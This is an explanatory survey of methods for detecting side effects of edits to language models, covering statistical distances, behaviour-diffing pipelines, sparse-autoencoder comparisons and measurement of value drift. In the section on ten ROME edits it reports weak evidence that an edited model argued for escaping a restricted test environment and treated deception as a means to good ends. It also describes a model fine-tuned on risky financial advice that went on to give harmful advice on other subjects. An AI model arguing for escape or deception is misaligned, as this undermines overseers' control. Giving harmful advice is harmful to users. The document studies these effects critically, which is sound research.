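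The kernel also treats some harmless changes as large ones. If the edited model begins every answer with an extra word but otherwise writes the same text, all later tokens move one place and no longer line up with the base model's. The distance also doesn't depend on which tokens occur together. Suppose the base model sounds warm when it agrees with the user and cold when it disagrees, and the edited model does the reverse. The distance is still zero if each token is as common at each position as it was in the base model's text.

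### How much model equality testing can detect

Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had compressed or given a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the model's text). Each test used 25 short Wikipedia extracts as prompts, with about ten continuations of up to 50 tokens per prompt. The median power (the rate at which the test detected a real change) was 77.4 percent. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

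Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the examples, or 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. They suggest that this result matters for unlearning and knowledge editing because it shows how hard it is to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of text.

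Cai and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested the method on compressed models. For smaller models, power stayed below 20 percent and was often close to the false alarm rate of 5 percent. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, which was a median over several models and changes and could include very weak cases.

For larger models, Cai and colleagues mixed answers from the original model and an 8-bit version. When only 20 percent of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test's power fell to about 5 percent. Because the formula squares the differences, replacing a fifth of the answers produces only a twenty-fifth of the distance that replacing all of them would. The test may therefore miss a side effect that appears in a small share of answers, even if those answers change a great deal.

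Trained classifiers did no better on compressed models. Cai and colleagues trained several to distinguish between text from four models and text from their compressed versions, and accuracy stayed between 48.7 and 51.7 percent. A very similar method had been about 98 percent accurate at telling different models apart.

Both groups also found differences between providers of the same model. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and 11 of them produced text that differed significantly from the output of Meta's published weights. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services at temperature zero, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model. These differences are another reason to run the base and edited models on the same server.

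### Detecting a change with one token

Some newer methods detect much smaller changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts to which a model has two almost equally probable first tokens. Even at temperature zero, tiny variations in the computation can change which of the two the model outputs. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so that the model always outputs the same token.

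To find these prompts, the method sends short random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later checks the model with three new answers per prompt. In tests on nine models, it distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the MMD test at the same cost. After a single step of fine-tuning, the new method's AUC was 0.87.

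Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider's public records confirmed that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 14-billion-parameter model.

The method is useful for checking that a base model has not changed during a long experiment. It gives almost no information about side effects, because the prompts are meaningless and the answers are one token long. A single training step that no user would notice can give the same result as replacing the whole model.

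### Comparing meaning instead of wording

Researchers can compare meaning with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) collect several answers to one prompt before and after a change. They calculate the similarity between pairs of original answers, and between each original answer and each new one. They measure the size of the effect as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, and use a permutation test to get the p-value.

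Rauba and colleagues designed the test to be insensitive to changes that affect only wording. For example, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should count as the same recommendation. The test is therefore a poor choice for measuring stylistic drift, such as a shift from impersonal to personal answers.

The test may also miss evaluative drift. The tenant's two opposite answers share almost all their words and the same topic, so an embedding model may place them close together. Rauba and colleagues caution that a non-significant result means only that the similarity scores revealed no change. Before using the test to detect changes in advice, a researcher should check whether it can distinguish between paired answers with opposite verdicts.

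### MAUVE

MAUVE, by Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, is a popular way to compare machine-written text with human text. It can also compare a base model with an edited one:

1. A language model, usually GPT-2 Large, turns each text into one vector.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors from both collections into groups of similar texts.
3. A program counts how many texts from each collection fall into each group, which produces two histograms, P and Q.
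4. The program mixes the histograms in different proportions, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculates the KL divergence of P and of Q from each mixture.
5. Each mixture gives a point with the coordinates exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c·KL(P‖R)), where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points.

The score is 1 if the histograms are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. Comparing each histogram with a mixture of the two avoids infinite divergences, because the mixture includes every group found in either collection. Suppose there are only two groups, and the base model's texts are split 50–50 between them and the edited model's 70–30. The equal mixture is 60–40, the two divergences are 0.022 and 0.020, and setting c = 1 gives the point (0.979, 0.980).

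Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE agreed better with human judgments of quality than earlier measures did, and they attributed this to its divergence curve. Pimentel and colleagues tested this explanation and concluded that the measure "was right for the wrong reasons". When they replaced the curve with ordinary KL divergence and kept the groups, the results were as good or better. Every measure they tried agreed better with human judgments when applied to groups of texts than to the original texts.

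MAUVE can miss a change of style because it groups texts before comparing them. The KL divergence between two models' texts is the divergence between the groups plus the average divergence within them, and MAUVE leaves out the second part. If every answer loses its hedges but stays in the same group, the score doesn't change. Pimentel and colleagues found that removing every "the" and "a" from the texts had little effect on the groups, but reordering the sentences had a clear effect. MAUVE is therefore better suited to detecting a loss of coherence than a change in word choice.

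The score also depends on the settings. Pillutla and colleagues reported that MAUVE could be very robust to the choice of clustering method and embedding model. But Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found in *SOL*, in an experiment with one generator and one dataset, that the score varied with the number of texts and groups. With the standard choice of one group per ten texts, it had not settled even at 5,000 texts. MAUVE scores are therefore comparable only if the researcher uses the same number of texts and groups, and it is essential to compare the base model with itself.

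### SOL

Kornhardt and colleagues proposed SOL (sliced optimal transport for language) to avoid some of MAUVE's weaknesses. MAUVE usually represents a text by the activation at its last token, which may contain little information about the beginning of the text. SOL uses the activations at all tokens, so each text becomes a cloud of points.

To compare two collections of clouds, SOL reduces each cloud to one number. It projects the points onto a random direction, sorts the resulting values and adds them up with random weights. Each collection is then a list of n numbers, one for each text. SOL sorts both lists and compares them entry by entry:

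W² = (1/n) Σ (x(i) − y(i))²

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two lists. For example, the distance between 1, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 5 is 1, because every entry has moved by 1. Up to a scaling factor, SOL is the square root of the average W² over many random directions and weights. If the language model that produces the activations never gives two different texts the same activations, SOL is zero only when the two collections are identical.

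In one test of SOL, the researchers gradually replaced a collection of web texts with copies of a single text. The variety of tokens within each text stayed almost the same, and the average perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, but SOL rose sharply. An unlearned model that gives the same refusal to many different questions might show a similar loss of variety. SOL also rose when the researchers shuffled words, inserted a repeated token, or removed one of two topics from a collection of news articles. It detected random tokens at the beginning of texts, which MAUVE missed.

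It is less certain that SOL agrees with human judgments better than MAUVE does. People had compared text from eight combinations of models and decoding settings. With activations from GPT-2 Large, the rank correlation with their judgments of how human the text seemed was 0.881 for SOL and 0.857 for MAUVE, the smallest difference possible when ranking eight items without ties. With Dream, a newer model that reads text in both directions, the correlations were 0.952 for SOL and 0.881 for MAUVE, but for how interesting the text was, the correlation was 0.762 for both measures.

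Kornhardt and colleagues built SOL to compare text generators with real text, especially generators whose exact probabilities are unavailable. Text from an autoregressive model, which writes one token after another, was at a distance of 22.2 from real web text, compared with 2.1 between different samples of real web text. A base model and its edited version are probably much closer to each other than to human text, and the experiments don't show whether SOL can detect a slight change of tone. A researcher could test this by adding tone changes of known size to the base model's answers.

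### Choosing a distance and interpreting it

The best measure depends on the kind of change a researcher wants to detect.

| Change of interest | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Several countable features, with a K–S test or paired comparison | Word counts can miss tone that depends on context |
| Wording and layout | KL divergence if token probabilities are available, otherwise MMD with the Hamming kernel | Layout can dominate the result |
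| Topic and general meaning | Similarity of embeddings | Opposite verdicts may look alike |
| Coherence and variety | SOL, or MAUVE with fixed settings | Insensitive to small changes of style (MAUVE) or untested on them (SOL) |

None of these measures is a good test of evaluative drift on its own, because none of them records the verdict in each answer.

A statistically significant distance is also less informative for edited models than for commercial services, where customers want to know whether the model they pay for has changed at all. Developers already know that an edited model has changed, and with enough text a sensitive test will almost always give a significant result. Comparing the distance with that for an unrelated edit by the same method is more useful than comparing it with zero.

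The size of a distance is hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues compared different versions of the same models on programming problems, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two versions explained only 39 percent of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs were far apart even though both versions solved hardly any problems, because one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

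One way to interpret the distance is to compare it with distances for known mixtures, like those in Dima and colleagues' experiment. The researcher replaces 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent of the base model's answers with a clearly different model's answers to the same prompts, and measures the distance each time. If the edited model's distance matches that of the 5 percent mixture, the intervention changed the text about as much, by that measure, as replacing one answer in 20. This gives a sense of scale, but finding out which answers changed and how requires a separate search.

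## Finding differences that nobody thought to test

A judge model can only score the traits that a researcher lists, and a statistical distance doesn't describe what has changed. After Pope and colleagues made ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B, it began to describe film actors as political exiles, a change nobody would have listed in advance. To find changes like this, a researcher can show a language model a set of answers from the base model and another from the edited model, and ask how the two sets differ. A second language model then tests each proposed difference, or *hypothesis*, on new answers.

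### From text collections to chatbots

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, developed this approach for any two collections of text. GPT-3 read five texts from each collection and proposed a difference, such as "is more positive". It did this 60 times with varying samples. Because so few texts can suggest a pattern that isn't there, a separate question-answering model tested each hypothesis on 400 random pairs, one text from each collection. A hypothesis's score was the share of pairs in which this model matched it to the right text. A useless hypothesis scores 0.5, as with an AUC.

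The researchers tried the system on 54 pairs of collections whose differences people had already described. With a smaller version of GPT-3 and no testing step, one of the top five hypotheses came close to the human description in 7 percent of cases. Adding a testing model trained for the task raised this to 31 percent, training GPT-3 to propose differences raised it to 61 percent, and a larger GPT-3 raised it to 76 percent.

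*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) let the user state what kind of difference to look for, such as the side effects of a drug. It also split each collection in half, generating hypotheses from one half and testing them on the other.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to chatbots. GPT-4o compares pairs of answers in batches of five and proposes scales on which they differ, such as "formal to friendly". Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each new pair is further along each scale. A program drops scales on which the judges agree too little (a kappa below 0.2) or the chatbots hardly differ. A simple classifier uses the remaining scales to predict which chatbot wrote which answer, and GPT-4o proposes more scales based on the pairs the classifier got wrong.

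After three rounds, the researchers could use ten scales to identify which model wrote which response in 80 percent of comparisons between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. With a fixed list of ten common traits, the figure was 72 percent. Llama was friendlier and funnier, and commented less on ethics. In another test, the researchers used only mathematics questions that both GPT-4o and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model had answered correctly. They could still use the scales to identify the model 97 percent of the time, largely because Llama explained each step under a separate heading.

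Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by GPT-3.5 and by humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that GPT-3.5 made up facts and took questions more literally.

Repeated runs of VibeCheck can produce different scales, and its rule for keeping a scale is lenient. The share of pairs in which one chatbot is ahead only has to exceed the other's share by 5 percentage points. With 500 pairs, if the judges see a difference in 60 percent of them, about 15 percent of scales would pass by chance even if the two chatbots were identical. This matters little when comparing GPT-4 with Llama, but a base model and its edited version may differ so slightly that most of the reported differences are false.

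### A search with a false discovery rate

The pipeline that Pope and colleagues built for edited models addresses this problem in six steps:

1. A program groups the prompts by topic. One set has 135 categories of statements about personality and values, with 1,000 statements in each. An embedding model helps sort the other two sets: 23,679 unfinished Wikipedia sentences go into 50 groups, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA go into 15.
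2. The base model and the edited model answer the same prompts.
3. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes the difference in at most 100 words.
4. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, acts as the *discriminator*. It receives the hypothesis, a new prompt from the same group and one answer, without being told which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the base model.
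5. A rank test checks whether the base model's answers get higher ratings than the edited model's. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure holds the false discovery rate at 5 percent.
6. GPT-5 summarises the hypotheses that passed as a list of themes.

Grouping the prompts keeps GPT-5 from comparing, say, one model's answers about religion with the other's answers about sport. Grouping also makes it possible to test how widely a hypothesis applies, since the discriminator can use the hypothesis on answers from other groups. The AUC for a hypothesis's own group is the *within-group AUC*, and the AUC for the other groups is the *cross-group AUC*.

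The search costs about $0.09 per hypothesis, or roughly $18 for all 200 groups. Most of this is spent on GPT-5. The discriminator processes far more text because it rates 120 to 400 answers per hypothesis, but it costs much less per token.

GPT-5's instructions tell it to focus more on content and meaning than on style or formatting, so the published version is better suited for finding changes in opinions or subject matter than for finding a slightly colder tone. A researcher mainly interested in stylistic drift would do better to change this instruction.

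### Thirty-six planted personas

To check that the pipeline finds known differences, Pope and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy instructed to answer like someone with a particular trait. They planted 36 traits, one at a time, including narcissism, an interest in music and a belief in Taoism. For each trait, they looked only at hypotheses from prompts about the other 35. A judge model decided whether a hypothesis described the planted trait.

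The pipeline recovered each trait in all four of its runs. On average, 65 percent of the prompt groups produced a matching hypothesis, and the average within-group AUC was 0.94. But a run counted as a success if just one of up to 35 hypotheses matched. The researchers had also chosen traits that show up reliably in free-form answers, which made the test easier.

Some traits were much harder to recover than others. A desire to influence the world appeared in 88 percent of the groups, but opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10 percent, probably because Gemini rarely expressed this view even when told to. Yet prompts about LGBTQ rights were among the best at revealing other traits, exposing 87 percent of them. Statements on contested subjects are therefore useful in a prompt set even if nobody expects the model's views on those subjects to change.

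### Three changed models

The researchers then searched for differences in three real cases. The largest change was *reasoning distillation*, in which a developer trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The other two were the ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 2 7B that had unlearned Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that passed across three runs of the search, with their average within-group AUC in brackets.

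| Change | Personality and values (of 135) | Wikipedia sentences (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108.0 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Ten ROME edits | 41.0 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The AUCs are probably slightly too high, because the same ratings determined both which hypotheses passed and what their AUCs were.

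Many of the hypotheses describe the same change, so counting them does not give the number of separate side effects. The count also depends on the pipeline's settings. By default, the pipeline regularly prompts GPT-5 with the themes already covered and a request for new ones. In a test with a different discriminator, turning this off raised the number of hypotheses that passed for the ROME edits from 9 to 18, partly because GPT-5 kept proposing the most obvious differences.

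After distillation, the model stayed on topic and worked through questions step by step, as expected, but it also described itself as an AI more often, supported human oversight and rejected harmful aims. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these values from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with human feedback.

### What ten factual edits changed

The edits raised accuracy on the edited facts from 36 to 98 percent. One made the model answer that Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. Another placed Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan, and a third changed the model's date for when the Soviet Kh-58 missile entered service.

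The edited model then brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers about other subjects. When it completed sentences about film actors, it often described them as exiles, political prisoners or human rights campaigners, while the base model listed their films and television roles. The hypothesis describing this change had a within-group AUC of 0.88 but a cross-group AUC of 0.56, so the distortion was strong on these prompts and weak elsewhere. Overlap between ROME's keys could explain why the edit affected other subjects.

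A standard yes/no test would have missed nearly all of these differences. The probability of agreeing with the statements about personality and values changed by only about 0.015 on average, yet about 41 of the 135 hypotheses passed. For statements about neuroticism, the probability changed by 0.005, but in free-form answers the base model wrote sympathetically about distress, while the edited model cited diagnoses and psychological scales. The hypothesis describing this difference had an AUC of 0.73.

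The evidence for ethical drift is weaker. Three hypotheses describe the edited model as more willing to use every resource to change the world, to argue for escaping a restricted test environment, and to treat deception as a means to good ends. Their AUCs are only 0.58 to 0.60, and the hypothesis about escape has a cross-group AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

Pope and colleagues also shortened these three hypotheses to their main points. The AUC fell to 0.56 for the hypotheses about resources and escape, and stayed at 0.59 for the one about deception. With the 200 ratings per hypothesis used for the ROME edits, an AUC must reach about 0.57 to be significant even in a single test. The ethical changes are worth investigating with prompts designed to measure moral judgement, but the search alone is not strong evidence that the edits made the model less ethical. It also covered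 only one set of ten edits, so it doesn't show how often ROME causes such changes.

### Why finding nothing was informative

For the unlearned model, GPT-5 proposed a difference for each of the 135 categories of personality and values. A language model asked how two sets of answers differ will usually come up with something, even if the difference is only chance. None of the proposed differences passed, because the discriminator couldn't use any of them to tell the models apart reliably. Their average AUC was 0.50. This is good evidence that testing removes invented differences, although comparing the base model with itself would be a cleaner check, since the unlearned model may really have changed a little.

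The model's values may have changed despite the null result. With 400 ratings per hypothesis and 135 hypotheses, the test had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a lone difference with an AUC of 0.62. If the ratings are normally distributed, this is a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the test could easily miss a smaller one. It could also miss a larger change if GPT-5 failed to describe it after reading 20 answers from each model.

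One hypothesis that passed on the Wikipedia sentences was that the base model gives concrete details about religious groups, such as names and dates, while the unlearned model often leaves blanks or asks the user to supply the missing words. Its AUC of 0.64 was the highest of any hypothesis for the unlearned model, so the damage was mild.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure becomes more lenient as more hypotheses pass, which explains part of the contrast between 0 of 135 hypotheses passing and about 10 of 50. Hypotheses could pass with an AUC of about 0.57 on the Wikipedia sentences, while a single hypothesis would have needed about 0.60 on the statements about personality and values. The procedure doesn't explain all of the contrast, since the average AUC on those statements was no better than guessing.

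The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the discriminator. Pope and colleagues repeated the search with two others. For the unlearned model, about 10 hypotheses passed across all three prompt sets with Qwen, 1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 2 with GPT-5-nano. Qwen's findings can still be true, because a discriminator that isn't told which model wrote an answer can reliably tell the models apart only if they differ. The other two discriminators were probably less sensitive, so a search with a weak discriminator could make an intervention look safer than it is.

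### A hypothesis can pass without being entirely true

A hypothesis can pass even if parts of it are wrong, because it only has to help the discriminator tell the two models apart. Suppose GPT-5 writes that an edited model's answers are "shorter, colder and more critical of landlords". If the answers are much shorter but otherwise unchanged, the discriminator can still identify many of them by length, so the whole hypothesis passes.

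One of the hypotheses about the unlearned model shows how this can mislead. It had an AUC of 0.57, covers sentences about music and lists several differences, including more gossip about court cases, more Korean pop music and an offensive quote containing a threat. Based on this hypothesis alone, GPT-5's summary includes the theme that offensive or threatening content appears in the unlearned model's answers. But the quote may have appeared only once in the 20 answers GPT-5 was given, and the discriminator may have relied on the other differences. A reader of the summary could easily conclude that unlearning Harry Potter had made the model abusive.

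The pipeline tests whole hypotheses but not the themes in the summary. Before acting on a theme, a researcher should turn it into a single claim, such as "the answer contains a threat", and test that claim on new answers from both models. This matters because some of the shorter hypotheses about the ROME edits lost much of their already small advantage over guessing.

The pipeline also discards hypotheses that give an AUC below 0.5, even though they may point to a real difference. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5 sometimes described the two models' mistakes in a way that made it unclear which model was more accurate. The discriminator could then tell the models apart but matched them to the wrong descriptions, which put the AUC below 0.5.

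### Comparing texts by their features

Another approach looks for differences with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks a language model's activations down into recognisable features. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers a, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

a = σ(Wx + b), x̂ ≈ x, with x̂ = Va + c

Training sets the matrices W and V and the vectors b and c, and σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. Training also penalises lists with many non-zero entries, so only a few features are active for any one token. Each feature then tends to correspond to a concept. If a feature is active mainly on words about dogs, a language model that reads examples of those words can label it "mentions of dogs".

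Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use sparse autoencoder features to compare texts. They run every answer, whichever model wrote it, through the same "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record whether each of 65,536 features is active anywhere in the answer. For each feature, they calculate the share of each model's answers in which it is active, then subtract one share from the other. For example, if a feature for clarifying questions is active in 30 percent of the edited model's answers and 18 percent of the base model's, the difference is 12 percentage points. A language model then turns the largest differences into hypotheses.

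This method revealed a side effect of fine-tuning in LLaVA-Next, a version of the language model Vicuna 7B trained to work with images. In ordinary text conversations, LLaVA-Next sometimes added nonsensical remarks containing words like "nobody" or "everybody". According to a judge model, the share of answers with such remarks was 8.6 percentage points higher for LLaVA-Next than for Vicuna. Sarcastic language was also more common, by 5 points.

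Comparing features cost between a half and an eighth as much as having a language model read all the answers, and it found larger differences on average. But it can only find differences that the autoencoder has features for. Jiang and colleagues had labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, possibly because Goodfire, which trained the autoencoder, had removed many linked to harmful content. A developer looking for evaluative drift may need those features most.

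### Which search works better

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the two approaches. In their language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the answers to each prompt. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis. For the autoencoder method, they adapted the procedure of Jiang and colleagues so that the reader model sees the prompt as well as the answer, because an answer such as "Yes, you should do it" could be about helping a friend or hurting one.

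Both methods used 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and a judge model tested the hypotheses on 500 others. *Frequency* is the share of test prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and *accuracy* is how often the judge then finds more of it in the expected model's answer. A common summary score combines the two:

score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears in 10 percent of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, as does one that appears every time but identifies the right model only 55 percent of the time. Reports should give frequency and accuracy separately, because the first behaviour could be rare but dangerous, and a developer might treat it very differently from a faint tendency across all answers.

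The methods had similar accuracy overall. For two models with known fine-tuning, both methods averaged more than 87 percent. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the language-model method averaged 63 percent and the autoencoder method 72 percent. The methods differed mainly in how abstract their hypotheses were. Three language models rated abstractness from 1 (single words or symbols) to 5 (broad patterns of behaviour). The language-model method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 in the three comparisons, and the autoencoder method between 2.4 and 3.5.

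For example, one hypothesis was that the newer Gemini version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". With the autoencoder method, the same change appeared as more use of the vertical bars and hyphens that create a table. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent.

One of the fine-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on risky financial advice, which made it give harmful advice on other subjects too. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the answers had become much shorter, falling from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The autoencoder method found more detail about the financial advice, such as a preference for aggressive growth strategies. The hypothesis about growth strategies applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts and identified the right model in 14 of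 them. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is 0.006, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 40 hypotheses the method generates.

For most side effects on tone or values, the language-model method is the better starting point because its hypotheses are easier to interpret. The autoencoder method is useful for checking wording and layout. It also takes less compute when a developer compares many edited models, because each answer goes through the reader model only once.

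### The assumption that neither method found

The other fine-tuned model was Gemma 2 9B, which had been trained to assume that the user is a woman without saying so. Neither method found this assumption, but both found real side effects of the training. The fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. The language-model method also found that the model made up more facts.

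Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The model did show the assumption when they asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring it out. The researchers had both models answer each of these 200 times. A judge found signs of the assumption in less than 7 percent of either model's answers, and the two models did not differ significantly. A set of 513 promising prompts, chosen from almost 20,000, gave the same result.

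The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge classified only one as assuming a female user.

The search failed mainly because of the prompts. Questions about clothes, health or relationships might have revealed the assumption, but a developer who doesn't already suspect it has little reason to include them. It therefore helps to write prompts for many ordinary situations in which a model might treat users differently, rather than rely only on a random sample of conversations.

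### Looking at tokens the model almost wrote

Token probabilities can reveal a change before it appears in an answer. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, give both models the same ordinary web text. At each position, a program calculates

Δ(t) = edited model's logit for t − base model's logit for t

where t is a possible next token and its logit is the number that the model converts into a probability. The program notes the tokens with the largest increases at each position, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A model trained on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher logit even in a text about something else. The token may still be far too improbable for the model to write it.

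In a model where researchers had planted hidden biases, one pass over general text produced tokens related to about a third of the biases, without any prompts aimed at them. The method can also separate several changes. In a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, one group of tokens concerned baking and another concerned code. A third group consisted almost entirely of words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Similarly, the assessment-form style of the ROME edits may have come from the format of their questions.

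Someone still has to interpret a list of tokens. The list could show that an edited model now mentions Albania unusually often, but it would probably not show whether the model now recommends telling the landlord about a leak. The choice of calculation also affects which differences are found. Kempf and colleagues looked for positions where KL divergence was high relative to the models' uncertainty, and had both models continue the text from those positions. They found mostly changes in formatting, such as bold text in place of headings.

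Researchers can also compare the two models' activations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this can produce false positives. Fine-tuning may rotate the direction that represents a concept, so that an old feature looks like a new one. Even a feature that really is new may not affect what the model writes. Findings from tokens or activations are therefore best used to suggest new prompts, which can show whether the suspected change appears in the model's responses.

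## Measuring changes in values and moral judgement

One search for differences suggested that a model had become more willing to justify deception after ten factual edits with ROME. Such a change is harder to confirm than a change of tone, partly because moral questions often have no agreed answer. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) includes a dilemma in which the family of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak asks a doctor to end the patient's life. The benchmark labels refusal as the good action. If an edited model switches to the other answer, its "moral accuracy" falls, although thoughtful people defend both answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting how many verdicts changed and in which direction, without calling either answer correct.

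A model's stated values may also differ from its advice. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a distinction from economics between *stated preferences*, the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and *revealed preferences*, the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. An edited model could still endorse honesty in general but advise a tenant to hide a leak.

### The same verdict with less confidence

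A change in hedging can look like a change of opinion. Suppose the tenant asks again whether to report the repaired leak:

- **Base model:** "Tell your landlord. Water can stay under a floor for weeks, and damp wood rots."
- **Edited model:** "It may be worth telling your landlord, since water can sometimes stay under a floor for weeks."

The base model's answer and the edited model's answer both recommend telling the landlord. A judge model that rates advice from −2 (firmly against telling) to 2 (firmly in favour) might score the first answer 2 and the second 1. If 100 answers all change this way, the average falls from 2 to 1.

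The average would also fall to 1 if 25 of the 100 answers became firm advice to keep quiet and the other 75 stayed the same, since (75 × 2 − 25 × 2)/100 = 1. The researcher should record the verdict and its firmness separately to distinguish these reversals from more hedging. All 100 answers still recommend telling the landlord if the model only hedges more, but only 75 do after the reversals.

Weaker wording can still reflect weaker support for telling the landlord. One check is to ask questions with no moral content, such as how a crocodile differs from an alligator. If the edited model hedges more there too, the change is probably stylistic. Another check is to use a case where the base model advises against contacting the landlord, such as a light bulb the tenant has already replaced. General hedging would weaken that advice as well, while a shift towards keeping quiet would leave it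 equally firm or make it firmer.

### Questionnaires, forced choices and open-ended writing

A questionnaire asks a model how strongly it agrees with a statement, or what it would do in some situation. It takes little compute, but it measures only stated values. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models' answers about themselves predict their behaviour. A model's own answers scored 0.24 at predicting its behaviour, while other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking the model about itself. A questionnaire may therefore mostly measure a general idea of how AI systems behave, and an edit could change the model's advice without changing that idea.

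*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also found that self-reports and behaviour differ. It tests behaviour with ordinary requests, including one for a convincing argument for banning all guns in the US. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the size of the gap depends partly on how the researcher asks. A change that appears in only one question format is therefore weak evidence.

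A forced-choice question describes a situation and offers two actions. The model's answer is easy to record, but the model can't qualify it or suggest a third option. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses questions in which one of the two actions breaks a moral rule. It changes details of the situation, such as replacing "hostages" with "your family", but keeps the rule and the actions the same. Variations like these could show that a model makes more exceptions for relatives after editing, even if it follows the rule as often as before in the original scenarios.

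Open-ended writing is closer to everyday use. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests to give 2,490,576 prompts. The issues and templates come from real conversations with language models. The benchmark scores each text as for, neutral on or against the issue, and defines issue bias as a consistent tendency towards one stance. Some of these tendencies are desirable, so developers measuring side effects should compare the edited model with the base model rather than with perfect neutrality.

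To detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share of answers that support one position on an issue, a researcher needs about 390 independent answers from each model. Covering all 212 issues takes about 165,000 answers from the two models combined, before any correction for multiple tests. Comparing the models prompt by prompt could reduce that number.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it can miss |
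|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Stated values | Changes in advice and behaviour |
| Forced choice | A verdict in a specific case | Hedging, reasons and other options |
| Open-ended writing | The stance a user would read | Small changes, unless the sample is large |

These instruments can give conflicting results for the same edited model, as the yes/no statements and free-form answers did after the ROME edits. When this happens, the answers closest to what users will receive deserve more weight. But open-ended answers need a judge, and a judge that mistakes caution for opposition will report a change of stance when the model is only hedging more.

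### Anthropic's feature-steering study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of this kind, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and political views. It tested each feature on BBQ, on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, and on two benchmarks of general knowledge. Steering had relatively little effect on general knowledge at strengths between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

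Steering some features changed the model's opinions on subjects the features didn't seem to be about. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. A feature that was active in discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. These figures compare strong steering in opposite directions, so the change from the unsteered model is probably smaller.

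A feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent. Anthropic interprets 50 percent as neutral, but a model that chose at random would get the same result. Open-ended answers would show whether the model was presenting both sides or had stopped responding to the question.

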